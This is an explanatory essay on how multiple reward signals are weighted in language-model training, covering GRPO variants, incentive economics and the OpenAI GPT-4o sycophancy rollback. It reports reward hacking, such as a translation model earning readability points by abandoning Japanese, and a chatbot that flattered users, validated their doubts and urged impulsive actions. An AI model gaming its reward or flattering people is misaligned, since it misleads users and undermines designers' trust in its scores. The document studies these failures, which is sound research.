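Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero. Dividing by the standard deviation stops questions whose rewards vary widely from dominating the training.

With several rewards, developers usually add them up before calculating the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that the correlation between one reward and the advantage is then:

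correlation = Cov(Rᵢ, R) ÷ (σᵢ × σ)

Here R is the total, σᵢ is the standard deviation of the single reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. The same covariance appears in the effective weight. If accuracy and warmth were unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 4, their correlations with the advantage would be 0.24 and 0.97, so the model would learn almost entirely from warmth.

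Ichihara and colleagues also trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more from answer to answer. One model, a version of Meta's Llama, raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It eventually stopped writing Japanese, because plain English sentences scored 0.99 for readability.

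An AI judge preferred Llama's translations to those of the untrained model only 36% of the time. When the researchers rescaled each reward separately, the figure rose to 69%. Two other models also gained readability and lost accuracy under GRPO, but the judge still preferred them to their untrained versions, 66% and 53% of the time. The spread of the readability reward was therefore only part of Llama's problem. The readability measure was also faulty, because it gave English text a nearly perfect score as Japanese, and the reward's large spread made this fault more harmful.

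### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, points out that GRPO also discards information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for being short. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are the same. An answer that is better than the other on both criteria therefore gets no larger an advantage than one that is better on only one.

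Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, multiplies each result by its weight, and adds them up. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The table leaves out this last step, which doesn't affect the comparison.

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
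| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

The example exaggerates the problem, because with only two answers any difference produces the same pair of advantages. But GDPO also did better with larger groups. In a tool-calling test with four answers per question, it raised a small model's average accuracy to 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. Simply leaving out the division by the standard deviation gave an accuracy of only 29.3%, and the model never learned the required output format.

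Normalising each reward separately makes the units irrelevant, which is useful when they are arbitrary, but it also erases any meaningful scale. Suppose one answer has a 0.1% chance of getting a heart and a helpfulness score of 90 out of 100, while another has a 0.2% chance and a score of 10. After separate normalisation, the tiny difference in hearts counts as much as the 80-point difference in helpfulness, so the two answers tie if the rewards are weighted equally.

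Dividing each reward by its standard deviation also changes how much the rewards count relative to each other from one question to the next. Suppose that accuracy and warmth have equal weights. If the answers to one question have a standard deviation of 2 for accuracy and 10 for warmth, a point of accuracy counts as much as five points of warmth. If the next question reverses those figures, a point of accuracy counts as much as a fifth of a point of warmth. Choosing this method is as much a value judgement as choosing the weights, because it makes the influence of a point depend on how much the model's answers happen to differ on that reward.

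Many designers will still prefer normalising each reward separately to using a sum that one reward dominates. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes training an image generator with two rewards, a score learned from preferences between images and a checklist of whether the image matched the request. Their spreads were so different that the weight between them was extremely hard to tune. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while training on both after normalising each separately improved both.

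### When one reward is easier to earn

Even after separate normalisation, the weights may have much less effect than a designer expects. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. They then lowered the weight on length. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult American contest for school students.

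| Length reward | Weight on length | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| | 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| | 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Only for short answers that are correct | 1 | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| | 0.75 | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| | 0.5 | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often the model went over the length limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to writing less being much easier to learn than solving harder problems. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while the share of correct answers fell at first.

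The formula for the advantage suggests one reason why the weight had so little effect. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. Under GRPO the weight on length then cancels out, because it multiplies both the difference from the mean and the standard deviation that difference is divided by. Under GDPO it doesn't cancel, but even a smaller weight pushes the model towards shorter answers, since no other signal in that group counteracts it. Later in training, when almost every answer is short, length hardly varies and has almost no influence at any weight.

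What worked better was to pay the length reward only when the answer was also correct:

| Answer | Length reward for any short answer | Same, with half the weight | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a *conditioned reward* like this, the model gains nothing by making a wrong answer shorter. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, equivalent to between one and two more of the contest's 30 problems. The share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, though it stayed far below the original 85.6%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much accuracy matters compared with length. Across five sets of problems, average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 68.8% to 70.4%.

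Liu and colleagues add that the weights behave more predictably once the length reward depends on correctness. This was true under GRPO, where the share of overlong AIME answers rose steadily from 29% to 51% as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25. Under GDPO, however, the share jumped from 12% to 32% at the first reduction and then barely changed, and accuracy was never higher than at full weight.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026) used a similar condition for image captions. AI judges scored captions for correctness, coverage and quality of language, but the language score counted only if the caption's length was within set limits relative to a reference caption. Without these limits, a model could cover more of the picture by rambling, or avoid mistakes by writing very little.

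In NVIDIA's mathematics experiment, a program could check both rewards by comparing the answer with a key and counting tokens. Hearts, replies and return visits have no answer key, so only the experiment's arithmetic applies to user behaviour. The formulas for variance and advantage work with any numbers, but they can't show whether hearts are easier to earn than accuracy, or whether a designer should count hearts only on accurate answers. Counting them that way would also require a reliable judge of accuracy in ordinary conversation. The arithmetic also depends on the set-up. Meta gave each of its rewards separate prompts, so a reward with a large spread couldn't outweigh another within the same group of answers.

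### Rival corrections

Later papers disagree about what is wrong with GRPO. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Its square is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the rewards, and in the paper's example with four answers, one large-scale reward accounts for 91% of that sum. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale, and leaves the total reward unchanged.

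For any one question, this changes the size of the update but not its direction. A reward with a large spread still dominates the comparison between answers, as under GRPO. Unlike GDPO, CorrGRPO treats the scale of a reward as meaningful. It therefore keeps the trade-offs a designer intended when choosing scales and weights deliberately, which GDPO overrides, but it also keeps any trade-offs that result from accidental scales.

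A model with 7 billion parameters solved 24.1% of 228 programming problems after training with CorrGRPO, compared with 16.2% for GDPO and 15.8% for GRPO. Because CorrGRPO's update for each question has the same direction as GRPO's, the gain over GRPO must come from the size of the updates, such as how much one question counts relative to another. The scoring formula in this test also counts some failures several times. A syntax error directly lowers the score by only 0.05 points, but it also stops the program from compiling, running or passing its tests, so a program that would otherwise have passed loses at least 0.95 points. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't correct badly chosen rewards.

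*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that fixed weights are the problem, because models master different rewards at different times. When a model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences between answers are mostly noise, and GDPO magnifies them. In one example, normalisation turns a meaningless difference of 0.05 into 1.41, nearly as large as the 1.73 from a reward the model is still learning. This reverses the order of the top two answers.

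It isn't always obvious which reward a model will master first. In one set of tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while formatting, which seems simpler, improved later. SAW continually adjusts each reward's weight in proportion to that reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. Adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy only slightly, from 33.8% to 34.0% on a smaller model and from 35.6% to 36.6% on a larger one.

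*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. In the simplest version, a reward whose average is 90% of the maximum keeps a tenth of its weight. The method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics problems, though most comparisons used only one training run per method.

Both rules could go badly wrong with rare user actions. For a yes-or-no signal as rare as the Meta assistant's hearts, which follow about 0.1% of messages, the standard deviation is about 32 times the mean. For an action that follows half of all messages, the two are equal. If a designer applied SAW to the raw records of these two actions, hearts would get about 97% of the weight only because they are rare. The rule based on the maximum would treat hearts as 99.9% unlearned, even if the answers were already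 as good as they could be. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a reward's distance from its maximum may not match how much improvement is possible.

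## What happens to the signals once their total is being optimised?

An effective weight describes how much a signal matters among posts or answers that already exist. But a score that decides which posts people see gives writers a reason to write differently, and training changes a chatbot's answers directly. A signal that used to accompany good answers can then rise without the answers getting better. Economists studied the same problem in pay schemes, and worked out when a weighted sum misdirects effort and how much is lost as a result.

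### Paying for what the employer can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from an American dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In the simplest version of their model, a worker can move effort freely between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. An hour on the unmeasured task never earns a bonus, so even a small bonus draws all the effort into the measured one. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best by paying no bonus.

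Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A bonus for punctuality would draw the builder away from courtesy and attention to detail, which a homeowner can't easily put in a contract. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, and their contracts often reward punctuality. There is also some evidence from other trades. Anderson and Schmittlein found that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents on commission, where individual sales were hard to measure.

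The result assumes that the worker is willing to do some work without a bonus and that the tasks compete for the same effort. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, a bonus for test scores would become more useful. The right weight on a signal therefore depends on how good the signal is, what the other signals miss, and whether the tasks compete for effort.

### The angle between value and score

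Few scores are as lopsided as a bonus that ignores half the job. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, therefore measures distortion by degree. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out the mathematics for two actions, a₁ and a₂, which here could be work on a chatbot's accuracy and its warmth:

true value = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

score = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

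The numbers f₁ and f₂ form an arrow, f, that points in the direction in which true value rises fastest. The arrow g does the same for the score. Suppose effort costs half its squared length, ½(a₁² + a₂²), and the worker earns a bonus of b for each point of score. The worker does best by choosing a = bg, so the effort always points along g, and a bigger bonus only makes it longer. Writing f·g for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g|² for g₁² + g₂², the value left after the cost of effort is:

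net value = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

This is highest when b = f·g ÷ |g|², where it equals ½(f·g)² ÷ |g|². A worker who aimed at true value itself would choose a = f and produce ½|f|². Dividing the first by the second gives:

share of the ideal = (f·g)² ÷ (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between the two arrows. If f = (3,1) and g = (1,3), then f·g is 6 and both squared lengths are 10, so the best attainable result is 36 ÷ 100, or 36% of the ideal.

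| Bonus per point | Accuracy, warmth | True value | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.6, 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.2, 3.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 6 | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| Ideal effort | 3, 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The employer reaches 36% only by choosing the right bonus. Twice that bonus is no better than paying none, and anything higher is worse.

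A high correlation between score and value doesn't guarantee a small angle. In Gibbons's example, a division's earnings and the firm's share price may move together because both follow the business cycle, even though managers can raise earnings by neglecting the long term. Similarly, people may leave more likes on a feed during a big football match and also enjoy the feed more, but a new ranking that gets more likes won't necessarily increase enjoyment.

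The formula also assumes that the two kinds of effort are equally hard and that doing more of one doesn't make the other easier or harder. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) works through a case where only the first action has value but the score rewards both equally. The best attainable share is 50% if the actions are independent and 75% if doing more of one makes the other easier.

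### What better weights can't reach

Each signal has its own arrow, and the weights combine these arrows into g. Suppose one signal responds only to accuracy, (1,0,0), and another only to warmth, (0,1,0). By changing the weights, a designer can point g anywhere in the plane of accuracy and warmth, but not out of it. Now suppose that a third thing also matters, such as whether the user learns to solve the problem alone, and that f = (3,1,2).

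| Weights on accuracy and warmth | g | Best attainable share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | (1,3,0) | 26% |
| 1 and 1 | (1,1,0) | 57% |
| 3 and 1 | (3,1,0) | 71% |

Choosing good weights nearly triples the result, but no weights can exceed 10 ÷ 14, or 71%, because (3,1,0) is the point on the plane closest to f. To exceed that limit, the designer needs a signal that responds to learning.

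The new signal can respond to more than one quality. Suppose a survey question responds equally to all three, (1,1,1). Weights of 1 on the accuracy signal, −1 on the warmth signal and 2 on the survey then give the ideal, (3,1,2). The warmth signal has a negative weight, although warmth is valuable, because the survey's contribution already gives warmth twice its ideal weight.

*Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) gives the general rule for finding the best weights. The rule comes from a debate about the balanced scorecard, a set of measures that companies use alongside profit. Kaplan and Norton, who proposed the scorecard, feared that adding up such measures would let managers earn large bonuses by excelling at a few of them. Budde shows that a weighted sum can direct effort perfectly if the measures together capture the firm's objective. Having as many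 independent measures as kinds of action ensures this, but Budde thinks firms usually have fewer.

### When the score leaves something out

In Baker's model, a quality left out of the score gets no effort, but it can fare worse than that if the system can take resources away from it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a feed that affects four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of all four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score, because well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure.

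Suppose the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that neither can fall below zero. The model's formulas then give this path:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first because the feed had too little revenue and quality. After the second row, each gain in the score causes a net loss of value. Gaining the last 1% of the score removes almost 12% of the remaining value, so an optimiser that stopped slightly short of the maximum would avoid much of the damage.

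Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under certain conditions. The score must stay fixed while the system pushes it as high as possible. Some quality that the score omits must be able to fall very low. Changing the world far enough in any direction must also lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, so that no amount of revenue makes up for an ever-worse community. The theorem doesn't show how soon the decline begins, and no real feed optimises one score indefinitely.

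One remedy is to stop the system from changing anything the score doesn't measure, which is difficult when nobody has a list of what to protect. Another is to keep revising the score so that it covers whatever most needs improving at the time. This works in the model if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people can revise the score. Facebook made a similar revision when it cut the weight of its angry emoji, but took three years to do it.

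Designers rarely leave things out of a reward through carelessness. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward to an employment contract, since neither can cover everything, and concludes that designers should plan for a permanent gap between the reward and what people want.

A score can also fail by rewarding a step that is useful only as a means to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for such a step can keep a system repeating it indefinitely, if the reward can be collected each time. For example, if an assistant earns one point for solving a problem and 0.05 points for every further message from the user, twenty extra messages are worth as much as a solution.

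### When users do what they later regret

These models treat each signal as evidence of something the user wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their example is a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party while hoping the host won't refill it.

In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", and the user then carries on automatically. Otherwise the considered side decides. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and the chance that it is still interested after an item is q. Time spent on anything else is worth W per item. The averages are:

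items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items that the user wanted to see, and the second covers those viewed after the considered side had had enough. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results are:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
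| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Users view ten items in two of these rows, but they benefit greatly in one and not at all in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these cases apart, even if its sole aim is to make users happy. If it keeps making the content more moreish, engagement rises steadily until users suddenly stop using the platform.

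Adding more signals wouldn't necessarily help, because clicks and watch time could also rise with moreishness. Return visits are more informative, since the user's considered side decides whether to open the app. But they show only that the user expects a visit to be worthwhile, not how worthwhile. The model also assumes that people predict this correctly. Someone who underestimates the pull of the feed could keep coming back even when the visits aren't worthwhile.

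Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat moreish content as bad in itself. If items that are more moreish are also more valuable, session length and benefit can rise together at first and then diverge. Session length can therefore be a good guide to benefit over one range of content and a bad one over another.

### Weights for users and weights for creators

Some signals are better evidence than others, and *Choosing the Right Weights*, by Milli and colleagues, looks for the weights that make the best use of them. Two creators compete to appear first in one user's feed, and one of them has made the more valuable item. Each signal has three properties:

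- *Value-faithfulness* is how much more often the user performs the action on the better item than on the worse one.
- *Noisiness* is the variance of the platform's predictions of the action.
- *Strategy-robustness* is how costly it is for creators to push the signal up artificially.

The user benefits if the better item appears first. Milli and colleagues prove that the best weight for the user is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by variance, if prediction errors are independent across signals. If hearts are three times as faithful as clicks but their predictions have six times the variance, a heart should get half the weight of a click. The most faithful signal can therefore warrant a low weight because it is hard to predict.

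Strategy-robustness doesn't change which weights are best for the user. Gaming the score is equally hard for both creators, so they put the same effort into it and their ranking stays the same. The wasted effort still leaves the creators worse off, so they would prefer more weight on signals that are hard to fake, which make gaming less worthwhile. They can also benefit from very noisy predictions, which make the ranking nearly random, so that effort hardly affects it.

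Users still have reason to worry about gaming. The model fixes the value of each item, so it excludes creators who make worse items to get a better score. The Polish party whose posts turned negative to suit Facebook's formula may be an example. The two creators' efforts also wouldn't cancel if one could game the score more easily than the other.

Milli and colleagues tested the formula for users on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They used reactions from each month of 2017 to set weights, then ranked the following month's links. They assumed that a "love" reaction was worth one unit of value, and gave every other reaction a value equal to its correlation with "love". Their weights delivered more value than either weights based on value-faithfulness alone or Facebook's actual weights at the time, and their top-ranked links contained less misinformation and came from better-quality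 sites.

The result for value partly follows from the method, because Milli and colleagues used "love" both to choose the weights and to judge them. The correlations also compare counts of reactions, and a popular link tends to collect more of every reaction, which could make "angry" and "love" look more alike than they are. The result for misinformation is more convincing because it relies on fact-checkers' verdicts. But no users saw the new rankings, so the test couldn't show how users or creators would have responded.

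### The case for combining signals

There is a good statistical argument for combining signals despite their faults. If several signals reflect the same underlying value and their errors are independent, averaging them partly cancels the errors. The table shows the correlation between the average and the true value when each signal's error varies as much as the value does.

| Signals averaged | Errors independent | Half of the error variance shared |
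|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Combining signals can also make gaming harder. Under the assumptions Milli and colleagues make about manipulation, raising an average of four equally robust signals by a given amount takes four times as much effort as raising a single signal by that amount, because the creator has to raise all four. But they also assume that each signal takes separate effort to manipulate, whereas someone with a thousand fake accounts can use them to like, share and comment all at once.

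Developers use the same idea when they combine several reward models. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes work by Ramé and colleagues, who averaged the parameters of several reward models to smooth out their individual errors and found less reward hacking (raising the score in ways that don't serve its purpose). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why combining reward models helps.

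In the last column of the table, sixteen signals are little better than four, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share. Optimisation makes this worse, because exploiting the shared error becomes the easiest way to raise the average. If moreish content raises clicks, watch time and session length together, a feed trained on all three will still favour it. The argument for combining signals is therefore strongest when they are estimates of the same judgement and weakest when they share a bias.

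### Does a trained model respond like a paid worker?

Creators on a platform respond much as workers do, since they choose what to post and do the work of making it. Training adjusts a chatbot towards whatever scored well, whether or not the chatbot wants the reward or knows about it. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that the economics still applies if a trained model behaves as if it were dividing limited effort between different qualities.

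They describe its behaviour as a mixture, in which a share λ follows the score and the rest follows what the designer wants. For each quality, they compare the weight it gets in this mixture with the weight the designer would give it:

distortion index = λ × (weight in the score ÷ designer's weight) + (1 − λ)

If λ is one half and the score gives user satisfaction three times the weight it deserves, satisfaction has an index of 2, and a quality the score leaves out has an index of 0.5. Wang and Huang prove that, in their model, omitted qualities get too little effort whenever λ is above zero, so they call reward hacking inevitable.

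Wang and Huang's proof is sound for a system with a fixed budget of effort, but a fixed budget is a substantial assumption to make about training. A model that is still learning can become both more accurate and more pleasant, just as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed improved before it declined. Wang and Huang do propose ways to check the "as if" assumption, such as testing whether the model's choices stay consistent as its budget of text changes.

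Trained models seem to avoid something like effort. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes that training pushes them into a score's blind spots because high rewards take less computation to reach there. NVIDIA's mathematics experiment fits this, since its model learned to write shorter answers long before it learned to solve harder problems.

The penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its original version also resembles a cost of effort. If the penalty were half the squared distance from the original, training would move the model to a = bg, the same choice Baker's worker makes. But a worker's effort is a real loss, while distance from the original model may harm nobody. If only the true value matters and the distance is fixed, the share of the ideal is cos θ instead of cos²θ, so the earlier figures of 36% and 71% become 60% and 85%.

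Workplace remedies have counterparts in AI training. A weaker bonus corresponds to a stronger penalty or less training, and a fixed wage corresponds to not training on the signals at all. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that firms do best to hire managers whose own preferences lean towards whatever the firm measures badly. The nearest equivalent would be to start with a model that is already unusually careful about accuracy and then train it on hearts.

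Whether a score can be exploited also depends on how the company uses it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues about "unhackable" scores, meaning scores that can never rise while true value falls. If a system can vary its behaviour continuously in every direction, the only unhackable scores are trivial ones that never change and those that rank all behaviour exactly as true value does. In the example with f = (3,1) and g = (1,3), giving up one unit of accuracy for one of warmth raises the score by two and lowers true value by two. But if the company is only choosing between a few finished versions, an imperfect score can be unhackable if none of them makes such a trade.

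## What happened when chatbots were trained on user reactions?

In April 2025 OpenAI chose from several finished versions of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and released the one that had done best in tests with users. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such an update. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI does not give the full list of signals or their weights.

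The April update changed the model's use of feedback, its memory of earlier chats and the freshness of its data. It included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI narrowed the candidate versions to a handful with the best results for intelligence and safety, then tested those on some users in A/B tests. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

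OpenAI also asks experienced staff to chat with each candidate, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought the new model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody in this testing explicitly flagged *sycophancy*, the habit of flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

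OpenAI's release checks didn't test for sycophancy, although its guidelines for the model discouraged it. The company had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few experts, and it released HH because users had liked it.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and complaints began immediately. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every chat. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

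### How much did the thumbs data contribute?

OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because such data can favour agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

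OpenAI therefore didn't claim that the thumbs reward alone caused the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from the teams examining HH, who found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

An invented example shows how changes can pass separate tests and still fail together. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering answer one point less than a plain one, and each of two changes makes flattery worth 0.6 points more:

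| Version | Flattering answer's score minus plain answer's |
|---|---|
| Primary reward only | −1.0 |
| With either change | −0.4 |
| With both changes | +0.2 |

With either change alone, training still favours the plain answer, but by less than before. With both changes, it favours flattery, even though nobody has lowered the weight on the primary reward. OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show whether this happened, or whether it normalised the rewards, which would also change their influence.

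If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't be the whole explanation, because the version that OpenAI restored, a late-March model called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. In March, Altman had also been receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

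One possible cause is another kind of user feedback, in which users choose between two answers. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on these choices. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the released model so much that engineers kept using these signals in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

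OpenAI therefore probably added the thumbs reward to a model that users' preferences had already shaped. It hasn't published a comparison of the same model trained with and without that reward, so outsiders can't tell how much difference it made.

### Why the tests on users looked good

OpenAI's A/B tests compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should get better thumbs ratings even if its answers are no better. Because the tests and the reward both relied on user reactions, they could miss the same problems, so good test results were weak evidence that the reward had improved the model.

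In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This is sensible if the long-term measure captures whether ChatGPT helped people. But HH's users had also been more likely to return each day, so giving return visits more weight could have made HH look even better. Return visits might have fallen later as people tired of the flattery, but neither OpenAI nor the Times says how long the test ran.

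Other evidence also suggests that heavy use is a poor sign of benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so this doesn't show that use caused the harm, but a company still can't take rising use as proof that users are doing well.

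OpenAI's more useful promise was to treat problems with personality and other behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

### OpenAI's later statements about use

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about clicks or time spent. It said it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. OpenAI also reported that it had changed how it used feedback, but did not explain the change.

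That month OpenAI also released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

In December, Altman asked staff in another memo for "better use of user signals", the Wall Street Journal reported. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, took this to mean raising engagement even if it increased sycophancy. But the phrase could also mean accounting for the signals' faults.

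OpenAI made a more formal commitment in March 2026. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states the company's intention to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI also acknowledged that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with its guidelines.

A target for daily users doesn't contradict this commitment, because a company can pursue it by fixing bugs or adding features, without rewarding the model for it in training. But HH shows that a company's goal can shape a model without being part of the reward. HH was chosen from several versions partly because users returned to it more often. The commitment also leaves OpenAI to decide which time on the site is beneficial.

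Users' opinions don't easily resolve this. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. One of them wrote that other models could say "I love you" but that only GPT-4o had made them feel it. This is strong evidence that some people loved the model, but they could have loved it even if it was bad for them.

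### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is much better evidence about a single signal, because its three chatbots differed only in the weight on hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. The table combines the live results with scores from tests that Han and colleagues ran outside the app:

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
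|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

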